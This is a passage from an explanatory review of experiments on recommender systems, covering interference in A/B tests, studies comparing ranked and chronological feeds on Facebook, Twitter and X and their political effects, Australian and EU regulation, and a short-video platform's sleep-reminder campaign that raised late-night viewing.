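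*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) proposes a way to use all the data. Suppose a platform tests a ranking that gives more weight to watch time. Long videos make up 60% of what the new ranking shows and 40% of what the old one shows. If the two groups are the same size, the pooled data contain 50% long videos, which matches neither ranking.

Si trains an additional model to estimate the probability that each record came from the new version, which is 0.6 for a long video and 0.4 for a short one. To train the new version, engineers divide these probabilities by 0.5, the share of users who have it. Long videos then count 1.2 times and short ones 0.8 times, which restores the 60% share of long videos. To train the old version, they swap the two weights.

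In Si's simulations, this gave less biased and more precise estimates than the alternatives. But the weights must be accurate, and Brennan and colleagues note that the probabilities may be hard to estimate on a real platform. Neither separate models nor reweighting stops items from competing for the same viewers.

### Splitting users and items together

The separate markets at Weixin address both competition and shared data. Engineers randomly assign users and producers to the two versions, show each user only items from producers in the same version, and train each version's model on that version's data.

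Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, used the design on a Google short-video service with billions of users. They tested whether showing new and little-watched videos would increase the number that eventually found an audience. An ordinary test can't measure this, because a video that becomes popular through one group's viewing is then available to the other group too.

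They kept the shares of users and videos equal, for example 5% of each. Suppose that after launch, the system would show a million unfamiliar videos 100 times each, for a total of 100 million showings. A test on 5% of users provides only 5 million showings. If the test includes all million videos, each gets five showings, perhaps too few for any of them to become popular. If it includes only 5% of the videos, each gets 100, as it would after launch.

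The version under test reserved some places for new and little-watched videos. Once a video got a set number of positive responses, it lost this help and competed normally. Su and colleagues counted only the responses that came afterwards. With the new version, 119% more videos got over 100 positive responses within a week, and 59% more got over 1,000. Over three months, 48% to 54% more videos passed 10,000, one million or ten million responses. The gap between the two sides also kept widening, which Su and colleagues attribute to creators on the new side making more videos that found an audience.

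To test whether viewers benefit when more videos find an audience, the team hid a random part of the catalogue from some users for four weeks. The daily number of people who had a satisfying visit fell, and the drop grew over time. It was roughly proportional to the reduction in the number of videos that found an audience.

Su and colleagues infer that adding such videos would raise satisfaction. This is plausible, but the experiment measured the harm from removing videos, and people may gain less from extra videos than they lose from missing ones. The researchers note that the benefit could level off.

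### What a smaller catalogue costs

Splitting the catalogue makes the service worse for everyone in the test. In *The Price of Isolation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this effect at Snap by running such a split with the same software on every side, so that any difference came from the split itself. They studied posts that were new or had reached few people, which are the usual subject of these experiments.

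In one group, 10% of viewers could see such posts from 70% of creators, while in a second group, another 10% could see them from only 10% of creators. The second group spent 12.3% less time on these posts and finished 19.0% fewer of them. In a smaller group, with 2% of viewers and 2% of creators, viewing time was 29.8% lower and completions were 41.8% lower. The effect on the whole feed was about a tenth as large, partly because people watched slightly more established content instead.

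It might seem that a large enough platform could split its catalogue without harm, since 2% of billions of videos is still a great many. Shen and colleagues show that this depends on how rare excellent matches are. If match quality has an upper limit that many videos approach, the loss shrinks as the platform grows. If a few videos suit a viewer far better than all the rest, the share of engagement lost is the same at any size:

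loss = 1 − p^(1/α)

Here p is the share of the catalogue that remains, and a smaller α means exceptional matches matter more. For completions, Snap's data gave an α of 9.2. Going from 70% of creators to 10% leaves a seventh of the catalogue, for which the formula gives the observed loss of 19%. For the 2% group, the formula predicted a smaller loss than was observed. The data cannot establish which kind of distribution Snap has.

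If both versions run on equally small catalogues, most of the loss cancels out in the comparison. But the new version is then tested on a worse service than the one it will launch on. The test is also less precise, because cutting the share of viewers from 10% to 2% more than doubles the margin of error. By the formula, a company that accepts a 5% loss of viewing time would need 47% of all users and creators on each side, so it could run only one such experiment at a time. For completions, each side would need over 60%, which is impossible because the two sides would total more than 100%.

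The split affected creators too. Those in the 10% and 2% groups posted 2.4% and 3.6% less, respectively, than creators whose posts could reach 70% of viewers. A design meant to isolate the effect of a new ranking can therefore itself change how much creators post.

Ad experiments can sometimes avoid splitting the catalogue. When ads in both groups draw on one advertiser's budget, engineers can divide that budget between the groups instead. Shen and colleagues cite a LinkedIn study in which the bias without this precaution reached 230% of the effect.

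### Switching whole markets over time

In a switchback experiment, engineers divide the test into periods, randomly choose one version for everyone in the market in each period, and compare the periods. Gwern's test of banner ads used this design, switching the ads on and off in two-day blocks. In the marketplace example, all the sellers would have the new version at once, so none could gain at the expense of sellers without it, and the test would correctly show no effect.

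The number of periods limits precision. Four weeks of daily switching in one city gives 28 observations, even if the city has millions of users, and a holiday or a big football match can distort several of them. Using more cities helps if they do not affect each other.

Effects can also carry over from one period to the next. If a model learns from unfamiliar videos on Monday and still uses that knowledge on Tuesday, when the old version is back, both versions benefit. Daily switching would then reproduce the misleading loss of 1%. Longer periods reduce this problem but leave fewer periods to compare. Brennan and colleagues add that switchbacks need a large share of traffic for short periods, which companies dislike.

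### Modelling the interference

A company can instead keep the ordinary test and correct its result. Farias and colleagues do this by crediting each video with all the viewing from its start until the viewer leaves, not just the time spent on that video. In their 30-minute example, the first video gets credit for 30 minutes whether or not it is improved, and later videos get credit for whatever time remains, so the estimated effect is correctly zero.

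In simulations of Douyin, the simple comparison had an error at least nine times the size of the true effect. The new method's average squared error was 99% lower than the best alternative's. The method can be used without knowing how much time or patience each viewer has left, but the later viewing adds random variation to every video's credit.

Zhan and colleagues modeled the competition. They trained a neural network on data from the mixed market at Weixin to estimate how the old algorithm scored each of 15 candidate videos and how the new algorithm changed those scores. Other models predicted how a viewer would respond to each video. They then calculated what would happen if every video had the new scores, and if every video had the old ones. They used the random assignment of creators to correct errors in the models.

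The results were close to those from the separate markets on all three measures, including the one where the ordinary test gave the wrong sign. The method needs only one mixed market, but it suits the last stage of ranking, when few candidates remain, and its correction fails if the models are badly wrong. It also treats the supply of videos as fixed.

### The market after launch

None of these designs measures how the whole market changes after everyone gets the new version. Zhan and colleagues caution that even their separate markets, each a third of the platform, may not predict the effect on the whole platform. A market with 5% of users and creators, run for a few months, resembles a full launch even less.

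Suppose a new ranking would raise the income from long videos by 30%. In a test that splits creators into two groups, those given the new ranking get the full increase and may start making longer videos. But a studio considering entering the business has little reason to invest, because it can't choose its group and the test will soon end. After a launch, every studio can get the increase for as long as the ranking lasts. Studios may then hire staff, rival platforms may raise their payments to keep creators, and the extra supply may reduce what each long video earns.

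Measuring those changes would require a second complete platform that kept the old version. A company can launch in some countries before others and compare them, but the countries often share creators, videos and a model. In the test that Brennan and colleagues studied, newly published content gained viewers even in countries that did not have the new version.

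## From 2020: What turning the algorithm on or off does to users and politics

Most of the tests described so far compared two versions of a ranking. Researchers have also studied whether a larger change, removing the ranked feed or giving it to people for the first time, alters people's political opinions. The effect seems to depend on which feed people had before the experiment.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

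Before the 2020 US presidential election, Meta and a group of outside academics agreed to run experiments on consenting users. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Prithvi Iyer, 2023) describes the designs. In the best-known experiment, the researchers recruited adults through invitations at the top of their Facebook and Instagram feeds. From 24 September to 23 December, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first, while the rest kept the ranked feed. Guess and colleagues published the results in *Science* in July 2023.

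People with the chronological feed used the services less. The University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms in 2020 Election* reports that the average participant in the ranked group spent 73% more time on the platform each day than American users in general, compared with 37% more in the chronological group. The chronological group therefore spent about 21% less time there than the ranked group (1.37/1.73 ≈ 0.79). Cunningham and colleagues put the falls at 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Some of the lost time went to competitors, since the chronological group spent about two more hours on TikTok and nearly six more on YouTube over the study.

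The table shows how the chronological feed changed what people saw.

| Share of the feed | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Political content | +15.2% | +4.8% |
| Content from untrustworthy sources | +68.8% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil posts | −43% | No decrease |

The 68.8% increase in content from untrustworthy sources raised their share of the average Facebook feed from about 2.6% to roughly 4.4%. The chronological feed also contained less from politically like-minded sources (48.1% instead of 53.7%) and slightly less from politically opposed sources (18.7% instead of 20.7%). It contained more from moderate friends and from sources with mixed audiences.

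Despite these changes, the two groups did not differ significantly after three months in their views on issues, political knowledge or affective polarisation (hostility towards the opposing party). Two related experiments on Facebook did not detectably change polarisation either. One removed reshared posts, which cut political news by more than half and left participants knowing less about the news. The other reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third.

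Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic team, offered three possible reasons. Three months may be too short, people also get information elsewhere, and the platforms had already existed for many years. If a ranked feed has most of its influence early on, removing it from long-time users would show little of that influence.

Meta could veto a study design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, and the academics had the final say over the papers. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed to observe the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the academics' independence.

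### The ranking that changed during the experiment

The ranked feed in this experiment differed from Facebook's usual one for part of the three months. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes.

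Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to track views of articles from more than a thousand news outlets. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, untrustworthy outlets' share of those views was about 24% lower than before. They conclude that the emergency changes may explain a considerable part of the difference between the two feeds.

A rough calculation shows how large that part could be. Suppose the changes caused the whole 24% fall, affected only the ranked feed, and applied to the 51 days of the 91-day experiment that began on 3 November. With Facebook's ordinary ranking, the chronological feed would then still have shown more untrustworthy content than the ranked feed, but about 46% more instead of the published 69%. If the changes had applied throughout the experiment, the figure would have been 28%.

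The calculation is only a guide, because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently. Guess and colleagues counted posts by users with two or more reports against them, while Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news outlets. Election misinformation may also have surged after the vote, in which case the 24% figure understates the effect of the changes.

Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking might have produced different results. That caveat answers the general objection that one ranking can't stand for all of them, but readers couldn't learn from it that the comparison changed halfway through. The null result for opinions therefore comes from comparing a chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of Facebook's ranking.

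Even the ordinary version of the algorithm includes quality terms that demote clickbait and similar posts. These terms may explain why a chronological feed shows more misinformation, so the difference is not evidence that ranking by engagement reduces misinformation. According to Bagchi and colleagues, some Facebook employees said the company withdrew the emergency changes for the sake of growth.

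### Twitter's chronological group

Twitter ran the longest experiment of this kind, keeping 1% of users on a chronological feed from 2016. They saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than other users, according to a 2022 paper that Cunningham and colleagues cite. When Facebook tested a partly chronological feed for ten days in 2018, time spent fell by only 3%, but it was still falling when the test ended.

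Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, used the chronological group to ask which politicians gained from the ranking. Most of them worked at Twitter. The group included nearly two million accounts active each day, and the researchers compared it with a sample of 4% of other users. Their measure was:

amplification = (share of the ranked group reached ÷ share of the chronological group reached) − 1

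If a party's tweets reach 12% of people with ranked feeds and 4% of people with chronological ones, its amplification is 200%. The researchers calculated amplification for elected legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. In six of the countries, the ranking amplified the main right-wing party significantly more than the main left-wing one, and in Germany the difference was not significant. The gap was largest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. The ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones.

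But for individual politicians, amplification had no significant relationship with party. Both findings can hold because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two parties each have two politicians, and each politician reaches 100 people on chronological feeds, with no overlap. Ranking doubles every politician's audience to 200, an amplification of 100%. If the first party's politicians both gain the same 100 people, the party's reach rises from 200 to 300, an amplification of only 50%. If the second party's politicians gain different people, its reach rises from 200 to 400, an amplification of 100%.

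These figures measure exposure, not whether anyone changed their mind. They may also be too low. People in the chronological group saw tweets that others had found through the ranking and passed on, so the two groups were more alike than they would have been on separate platforms. Twitter had also used differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the experiment had altered the algorithm whose effects it was measuring.

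After Elon Musk bought Twitter and renamed it X, researchers found ways to run such comparisons without the company's help. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, had 243 people install a browser extension that showed them only the ranked feed for one week and only the chronological feed for another, in random order. The ranked feed contained less news, but its news came from sources that were less extreme, less in line with the user's own politics and slightly more reliable. Wang and colleagues had predicted the opposite on all three points about sources. Participants' views of the platform hardly changed.

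### Switching the ranking on

Everyone in Meta's experiment started with a ranked feed, so the experiment could only measure the effect of removing it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both turning a ranked feed on and turning it off. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between the ranked "For you" feed, which was the default, and a chronological feed of accounts they followed. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov and asked which feed they used. They then randomly assigned each person to one feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 76% had started on the ranked feed.

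The table compares people who had to switch feeds with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it. The differences are in percentage points.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Share of top policy priorities that Republicans favour | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Found the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
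| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second are. On an index that combined all the questions about policy and current events, people who had the ranking turned on moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to take someone from the middle of the comparison group to about the 55th percentile. The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

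Party loyalty and affective polarisation did not change in either direction. People can apparently change their views on an issue within seven weeks without changing how they feel about the parties.

Differences between the ranked and chronological feeds could explain the shift. Participants' browsers recorded the first 100 posts of each feed. Conservative posts were 20% more common in the ranked feed, and liberal posts were 3% more common. Posts by political activists were 27% more common, and posts by news organisations were 58% less common.

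### Why switching off did not reverse the effect

A lack of data does not explain the second column. The switch-off comparison included more people than the switch-on comparison (3,759 versus 1,206), so it would very probably have shown an equal shift in the opposite direction.

Gauthier and colleagues think people started following accounts the ranking had shown them, and kept following them after it was switched off. To check, they examined participants' chronological feeds at the end of the experiment. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those assigned to the ranked feed had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who had never switched. Switching the ranking off had no significant effect on whom people followed.

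In this invented example, someone follows 40 accounts that post equally often, and activists run four of them. At any time, the share of posts from activists is 5 percentage points higher in the ranked feed than in the chronological feed. While using the ranked feed, this person follows two more activists.

| History | Activist share of the feed |
|---|---|
| Chronological throughout | 10% |
| Ranking switched on | 19% |
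| Ranking switched on, then off | 14% |

An experiment that switches the ranking on measures a difference of 9 points, from 10% to 19%, while one that later switches it off measures a difference of 5, from 19% to 14%. The person never returns to 10%, even though the feed is purely chronological again.

Following alone would therefore reduce the effect of switching the algorithm off, but not remove it. It could explain a result near zero only if people also respond more to accounts they have chosen than to posts the algorithm adds, which Gauthier and colleagues consider likely. Another possibility is that opinions last. Someone persuaded about Ukraine by a month of posts may stay persuaded after the posts stop, whether or not they followed anyone new.

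The two starting groups also differed, because the researchers could randomise which feed people switched to but not which one they had started with. People on the chronological feed had actively chosen it, and they were slightly older, more educated and more interested in news. Reweighting the data to correct for these differences did not remove the asymmetry. But people who change a default may have other traits, such as a wish for control, that make them react differently to a ranked feed.

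The explanation fits Meta's null result, since years of ranked feeds had already influenced whom those participants followed. Nobody has yet shown that switching the ranking on would have changed opinions on Facebook. X is an unusually political platform, and Gauthier and colleagues note that its effects may depend on its owner's preferences. Some studies have found political effects when people leave a platform and so also lose the accounts they followed. In a 2018 study, people who deactivated Facebook became less polarised.

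### Divisive posts and what users say they want

A ranked feed might contain more hostile posts simply because people like them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* by asking users about each tweet. In February 2023, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each of 806 people's ranked feeds, and the researchers obtained the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants rated all of these tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from.

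| Measure | Ranked feed compared with chronological, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side afterwards | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

People were thus slightly happier with the ranked selection overall but less happy with its political tweets. Twitter's own tests had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the service. For political tweets, this revealed preference, meaning one that researchers infer from behaviour, conflicted with the preferences people stated in their answers.

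Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets they had rated most highly. It was less angry and less partisan than the ranked feed. But nearly all of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the other side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People asked to choose their own political feed may therefore choose one that favours their own side. A platform would have far more than the study's 20 tweets to choose from, though, so it might find civil posts from the other side that readers would welcome.

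The ratings are immediate reactions, so they cannot show whether anyone's general view of the other party changed. Milli and colleagues also note that the chronological feed is an imperfect baseline, because people often follow accounts that the ranking has shown them.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

The strongest evidence that hostile posts themselves affect feelings comes from an experiment on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues described it in a 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, and *Science* published the final version in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

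The researchers built a browser extension that rearranged X's ranked feed as it loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including contempt for the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The software counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of them, and about a tenth of what participants normally saw met that definition.

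After three days with normal feeds, 1,256 people took part in one of two seven-day experiments. In the first, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which reduced exposure by 91%. In the second, it added about 11 hostile posts a day, which raised exposure by 23%. Each experiment had its own control group.

Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts raised the rating by 2.1 degrees, and seeing more lowered it by 2.5. The researchers compare changes of this size to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. Both estimates are imprecise, with plausible ranges from almost nothing to more than four degrees. While scrolling, people who saw fewer hostile posts also felt about 5 points less angry, and those who saw more felt about 5 points angrier, but these emotional differences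 had disappeared by the final survey.

The final survey was the day after the experiment, so the change in warmth may have faded soon afterwards too. The intervention was also much more targeted than a switch to a chronological feed, which changes many kinds of content at once. This may be why Piccardi and colleagues detected a change in affective polarisation when neither Meta's three-month experiment nor the seven-week one on X did.

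Accounts differ on whether the calmer feed reduced engagement on X. The preprint reports no significant effect on time spent, visits, likes or reposts. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, people with the calmer feed spent less time on X and liked fewer posts. The calmer feed could have caused a drop too small for a sample of this size to detect reliably. Piccardi and colleagues also found that hostile posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones, although political posts in general got more than others. A ranking could therefore spread hostility by favouring political posts in general.

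### Replies to posts people dislike

Replies are one way a system could draw the wrong conclusions about users' interests. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. Participants answered a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as tolerance and dominance, and the researchers compared their answers with the values expressed in posts from each person's two feeds.

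Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that posts from followed accounts tended to match users' values, while the posts that the ranking amplified tended to conflict with them. It adds that users engage more with content they disagree with. Epstein gives a narrower account in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), saying that people mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with, and that the conflict appeared in replies, which made up only 6.8% of interactions. If the ranking gives replies a large weight, a few angry ones can count for more than many likes.

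The pattern was stronger among Democrats. Epstein could not say whether this was because X had more right-wing content for them to argue with or because they were more willing to argue. Because the study was observational, it cannot show that replying caused people to see more such posts. People who like arguing might both reply more and follow links that lead to more arguments.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, largely accepted this diagnosis, writing in August 2026 that predicting replies had been the largest cause of ragebait. X had responded in July by giving reply predictions "a 15x boost" for friends' posts, which Bier said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. X's code from August raises the weight only fourfold, from 5 to 20, so Bier may have meant that X added 15 to the weight. X has not released data that outsiders could use to check the effect.

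### Do feeds reflect users or shape them?

One reading of this evidence is that a ranked feed mainly gives people what they already want. Without it, users of Facebook, Instagram and Twitter spent less time on those platforms, and their opinions did not change. Milli and colleagues cite YouTube research finding that people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and outside links, and so may have been looking for them. In Milli and colleagues' own study, users still favoured their own political side when they picked the tweets themselves.

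On the other reading, the feed changes what people think and choose. The result from switching the algorithm on at X is the most direct evidence, because users were assigned the ranking at random. The reranking experiment also shows that a particular kind of post can change feelings. The amplification of right-wing parties at Twitter fits either reading, since the ranking may have favoured those parties or responded to users who were already more interested in their tweets.

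Much of the disagreement is about how to measure what users want. The ranked feed serves people well when judged by time spent, but by their own answers it serves them only about as well as a chronological feed in general, and worse on politics. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found that young adults clearly distinguished between posts that draw engagement and posts they thought an ideal feed should prioritise. They also judged a feed as a whole, for instance by the balance of its viewpoints, which is hard to capture with a model that scores one post at a time.

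The readings are compatible if influence comes early and preferences then settle. A new user might follow some of the accounts the ranking suggests, get used to their posts and come to want them. Years later, the feed would reflect preferences it had helped to form, and removing the ranking would have little effect. The follows at X support the first half of this explanation. To test the rest, researchers would need to randomise new users' feeds and track those users for years.

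### When everyone's feed changes

Even a perfect experiment on individuals would miss part of a ranking's effect on political opinions, because opinions spread between people. Suppose a ranking moves someone's view of a policy by 1 point through their own feed, and by another 2 points through their friends if all of them have the ranking too. A test that removes the ranking for 1% of people would measure a change of about 1 point, because nearly all their friends would still have it. Removing it for everyone would change views by 3 points. If friends instead pushed views 2 points the other way, the ranking's total effect would be 1 point in the opposite direction from what the test measured.

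The Meta experiment had this problem. Iyer notes that people with chronological feeds still saw posts by friends who had ranked feeds and may have found things to share in them. Milli and colleagues add that Meta's study could not detect whether ranking changes opinions by changing what people post. Politicians and journalists also use social media to judge what the public cares about, and if the ranking misleads them, their decisions affect people who don't use the app.

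These effects could make the impact of a platform-wide change larger or smaller than the experiments suggest. The individual results still help predict the first few weeks, before other people have time to respond.

### Australia's plan for opt-in ranking

In September 2026, the Australian government was moving ahead with a plan to make social media algorithms opt-in, which would make feeds chronological by default, according to *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026). Hutchinson reports that Meta and other companies have repeatedly said that people claim to prefer chronological feeds but engage less when they get them. Hutchinson adds that scrolling less might be good for users even if it is bad for the companies.

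The experiments support the companies' claim about engagement. The total effect would depend on how many people opt back in. If 40% did, and the others used Facebook 20% less, total time would fall by 12%, assuming that people who opt in use it as much as everyone else. They may well be the heaviest users, which would make the fall smaller. Time could also fall further as people found fewer new posts from friends who had cut back. Participants in the Meta study could move to TikTok and YouTube, where their feeds were unchanged. A rule that also covered those services would make switching less attractive.

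The X experiment suggests that the political effects would differ between existing and new users. Existing users would keep the accounts they follow, so their opinions might change little. People who joined after the change and never opted in would miss the early period when the ranking suggests accounts. Any political effect might therefore take years to appear, as new users replace old ones. Its direction would depend on what the ranking had been promoting, which may differ between Australian feeds in 2026 and American feeds in 2023.

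The effects of a chronological feed also depend on how it is defined. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms' chronological test groups usually kept some filters for quality and variety. A rule requiring strict time order without these filters could make clickbait and misinformation more visible, as happened with untrustworthy content at Facebook in 2020. Strict time order also gives producers a reason to post more often, since each new post goes to the top, and experiments on a small share of users would not have revealed that response.

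Australia could learn a good deal by phasing in the change. If platforms gave randomly chosen new accounts the new default six months before everyone else, researchers could compare whom the two groups followed and what they came to believe. Before the change, researchers would also need to start recording what producers post, because afterwards there would be no unaffected Australian market to compare against.

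### Risk assessments under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling the user, but it does not require that version to be the default. Article 34 also requires these platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services, including risks to elections and public debate, every year and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must consider the design of their recommenders as one of the factors in these assessments.

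In such an assessment, Meta's 2020 study would be weak evidence that a platform's ranking does not polarise users. The study measured what happened when some long-standing American users lost a ranking that Meta had temporarily made more cautious. A systemic risk concerns the whole population, including new users, people whose friends use the service, and voters whose parties adapt to it. The switch-on result at X is equally weak evidence that every ranked feed moves opinion to the right.

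An assessor could ask for evidence that ordinary A/B tests leave out. A test on new accounts would capture the algorithm's early influence on whom people follow, and a record of earlier ranking changes could show how political producers' posts changed afterward. For a major redesign, the platform could launch in a few countries first and measure public opinion and the supply of posts there and elsewhere, though content shared between countries would blur the comparison.

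Assessors also need to know which ranking was running during a study. Bagchi and colleagues point out that Guess and colleagues registered their experiment in advance, while platforms do not register even major changes to their algorithms. The public still does not know the timing or effects of most of the 63 emergency changes. A dated log of significant ranking changes would let outside researchers check whether the control group's ranking changed during a study, and whether the platform behaved differently while it was being studied. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the Act could enable independent audits of this kind if regulators enforce it properly.

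## From 2022: Interventions from which the system learns

A dated log of ranking changes would show when a temporary change ended, but the recommender may keep recommending differently afterwards because it trained on what people did during the change. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, by Luo, Yao and Zhang of Washington University in St. Louis, presents a field experiment in which this seems to have happened. A Chinese short-video platform urged people to go to sleep, and they watched more videos at night during the campaign and for weeks afterwards.

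### The sleep-reminder campaign

The platform has more than 400 million daily users. A typical user gets about 400 recommended videos a day, watches 120 of them for at least five seconds and spends 1.8 hours on the app. For the campaign, 28 celebrities, including actors, singers, comedians and a pianist, recorded videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Most lasted under 30 seconds.

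From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform gave a randomly chosen 10% of users a modified ranking. When they used the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the software added a fixed bonus to the score of every reminder video. This made reminders more likely, though not certain, to appear in the feed. The bonus ended for each user once one reminder had appeared. The other 90% kept the usual ranking, which also showed reminders occasionally.

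Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from each group, all active on the first day. In their daily estimates, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treatment group during the campaign, and total use was 2.18% higher. The table shows their weekly estimates, which differ slightly.

| Difference from control group | Campaign week | 1 week later | 4 weeks later | 8 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
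| Use between 1 and 5 a.m. | +13.8% | +6.9% | +5.0% | +3.6% |
| Total use | +2.1% | +0.9% | +0.9% | Not significant |

In every week, the increase in late-night use is far too large to be due to chance. The evidence for a lasting rise in total use is much weaker, since most of the later estimates are only about twice their standard error.

A one-week A/B test would have shown that the campaign was failing at its stated aim, but it would not have shown that the increase would last. It would also have shown a gain in total use, which the platform treats as its central business metric.

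### Forced exploration

Luo and colleagues propose that the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. Because it rarely showed them such videos, it got few responses that could correct the mistake. The boost made it show one anyway, which they call forced exploration. Users responded well, so the system updated its estimate of their tastes and kept recommending more of this content after the boost ended.

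Recommenders tend to show less unfamiliar material. In *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026), engineers added videos on unfamiliar topics that a language model predicted each user might enjoy. These got 41% fewer impressions than videos matching the user's known interests, because the later ranking stages favoured familiar topics.

Engineers can also make a system explore deliberately. Su and colleagues tested a ranking that replaces each predicted score with a random draw around it. The range of possible draws is wider when the prediction is less certain, so a video with an uncertain score sometimes ranks first. Over six weeks, users responded positively to 1.25% more topics.

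To explain why ordinary use had not corrected the mistake, Luo and colleagues use a formal model. New data move the system's estimate of a user's taste part of the way towards its true value:

new estimate = old estimate + ω × (true value − old estimate)

ω is between 0 and 1 and larger when the new data are more informative. Updating the recommendations has a cost, so the system updates them only if the estimate moves by more than some threshold.

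Suppose the ideal feed for a group of users would contain 5% celebrity videos, the system shows 2%, and the threshold is half a percentage point. If ordinary use has an ω of 0.1, the estimate moves to 2.3%, too little to change the feed. If the campaign raises ω to 0.4, the estimate moves to 3.2%, and the system shows more celebrity videos from then on. The threshold represents retraining costs and similar obstacles, and Luo and colleagues do not claim to have measured it.

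### The evidence for each step

The boost reached its intended users. During the campaign, 18.48% of the treatment group got at least one reminder, compared with 2.26% of the control group. Of the 200,000 users, 68,520 never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. Among them, the two groups were almost equally likely to get a reminder and spent about the same time on the app.

The mix of recommended videos, which Luo and colleagues divided into 38 categories, also changed. Celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations rose by 1.46% during the campaign, from 2.03% to about 2.06% of the feed, and was 0.58% above normal over the next eight weeks. The shares of games, anime and sports also rose, while those of books, cars and military content fell. The categories that rose most were generally those that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos in fans' feeds before the experiment, which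 is consistent with the system having inferred a wider taste for entertainment.

But celebrity videos were a small part of the overall increase. After the campaign, seven other categories had larger relative gains in their share of recommendations than celebrity entertainment did, and the gain for games was almost seven times as large. By the paper's counts, treated users watched about 3.8 more videos a day during the campaign. Celebrity entertainment accounted for only about 4% of the additional videos, while games and film and television together accounted for a third.

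People also watched a larger share of what the system recommended in nearly every category. Luo and colleagues use this to test whether the reminders worked as advertisements for celebrities. If they had, the share watched should have risen most for celebrity videos and related ones. These categories did gain more recommendations, but the share watched did not rise significantly more in them than in others. The broad increase is consistent with a system that had become better at choosing videos within each category.

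The evidence on differences between users is the weakest. Luo and colleagues sorted people into fifths by how many celebrity videos the system had recommended to them before the campaign. The celebrity share of recommendations did not change in the top fifth, but rose by 1.1% and 1.7% in the next two and by 0.6% in the bottom two. They argue that the middle groups changed most because the system was least sure about them. But none of the differences from the top fifth is statistically significant, even though the analysis treats each person's days as independent observations and so overstates its precision. The theory could also have explained the opposite pattern, because the largest change in the bottom fifth could have meant that the system had neglected their tastes most.

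### What one reminder would have to do

The 14.75% rise in late-night use is an average over everyone in the treatment group, most of whom never saw a reminder. If the campaign affected only people who saw one because of the boost, the whole increase came from 16.22% of the group (18.48% minus 2.26%). Luo and colleagues estimate that these people's late-night use rose by 92.85% and their total use by 13.51%.

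Those percentages compare the increase with the average for all users, including people who never use the app at night. The boost could only reach people who opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., and those who did so often had more chances to see a reminder. The table shows how the implied increase depends on how much the people it reached normally used the app at night.

| Normal late-night use of the people reached | Implied increase |
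|---|---|
| Same as the average for all users | 93% |
| Same as the average for users active at night | 60% |
| Twice the average for users active at night | 30% |
| Three times that average | 20% |

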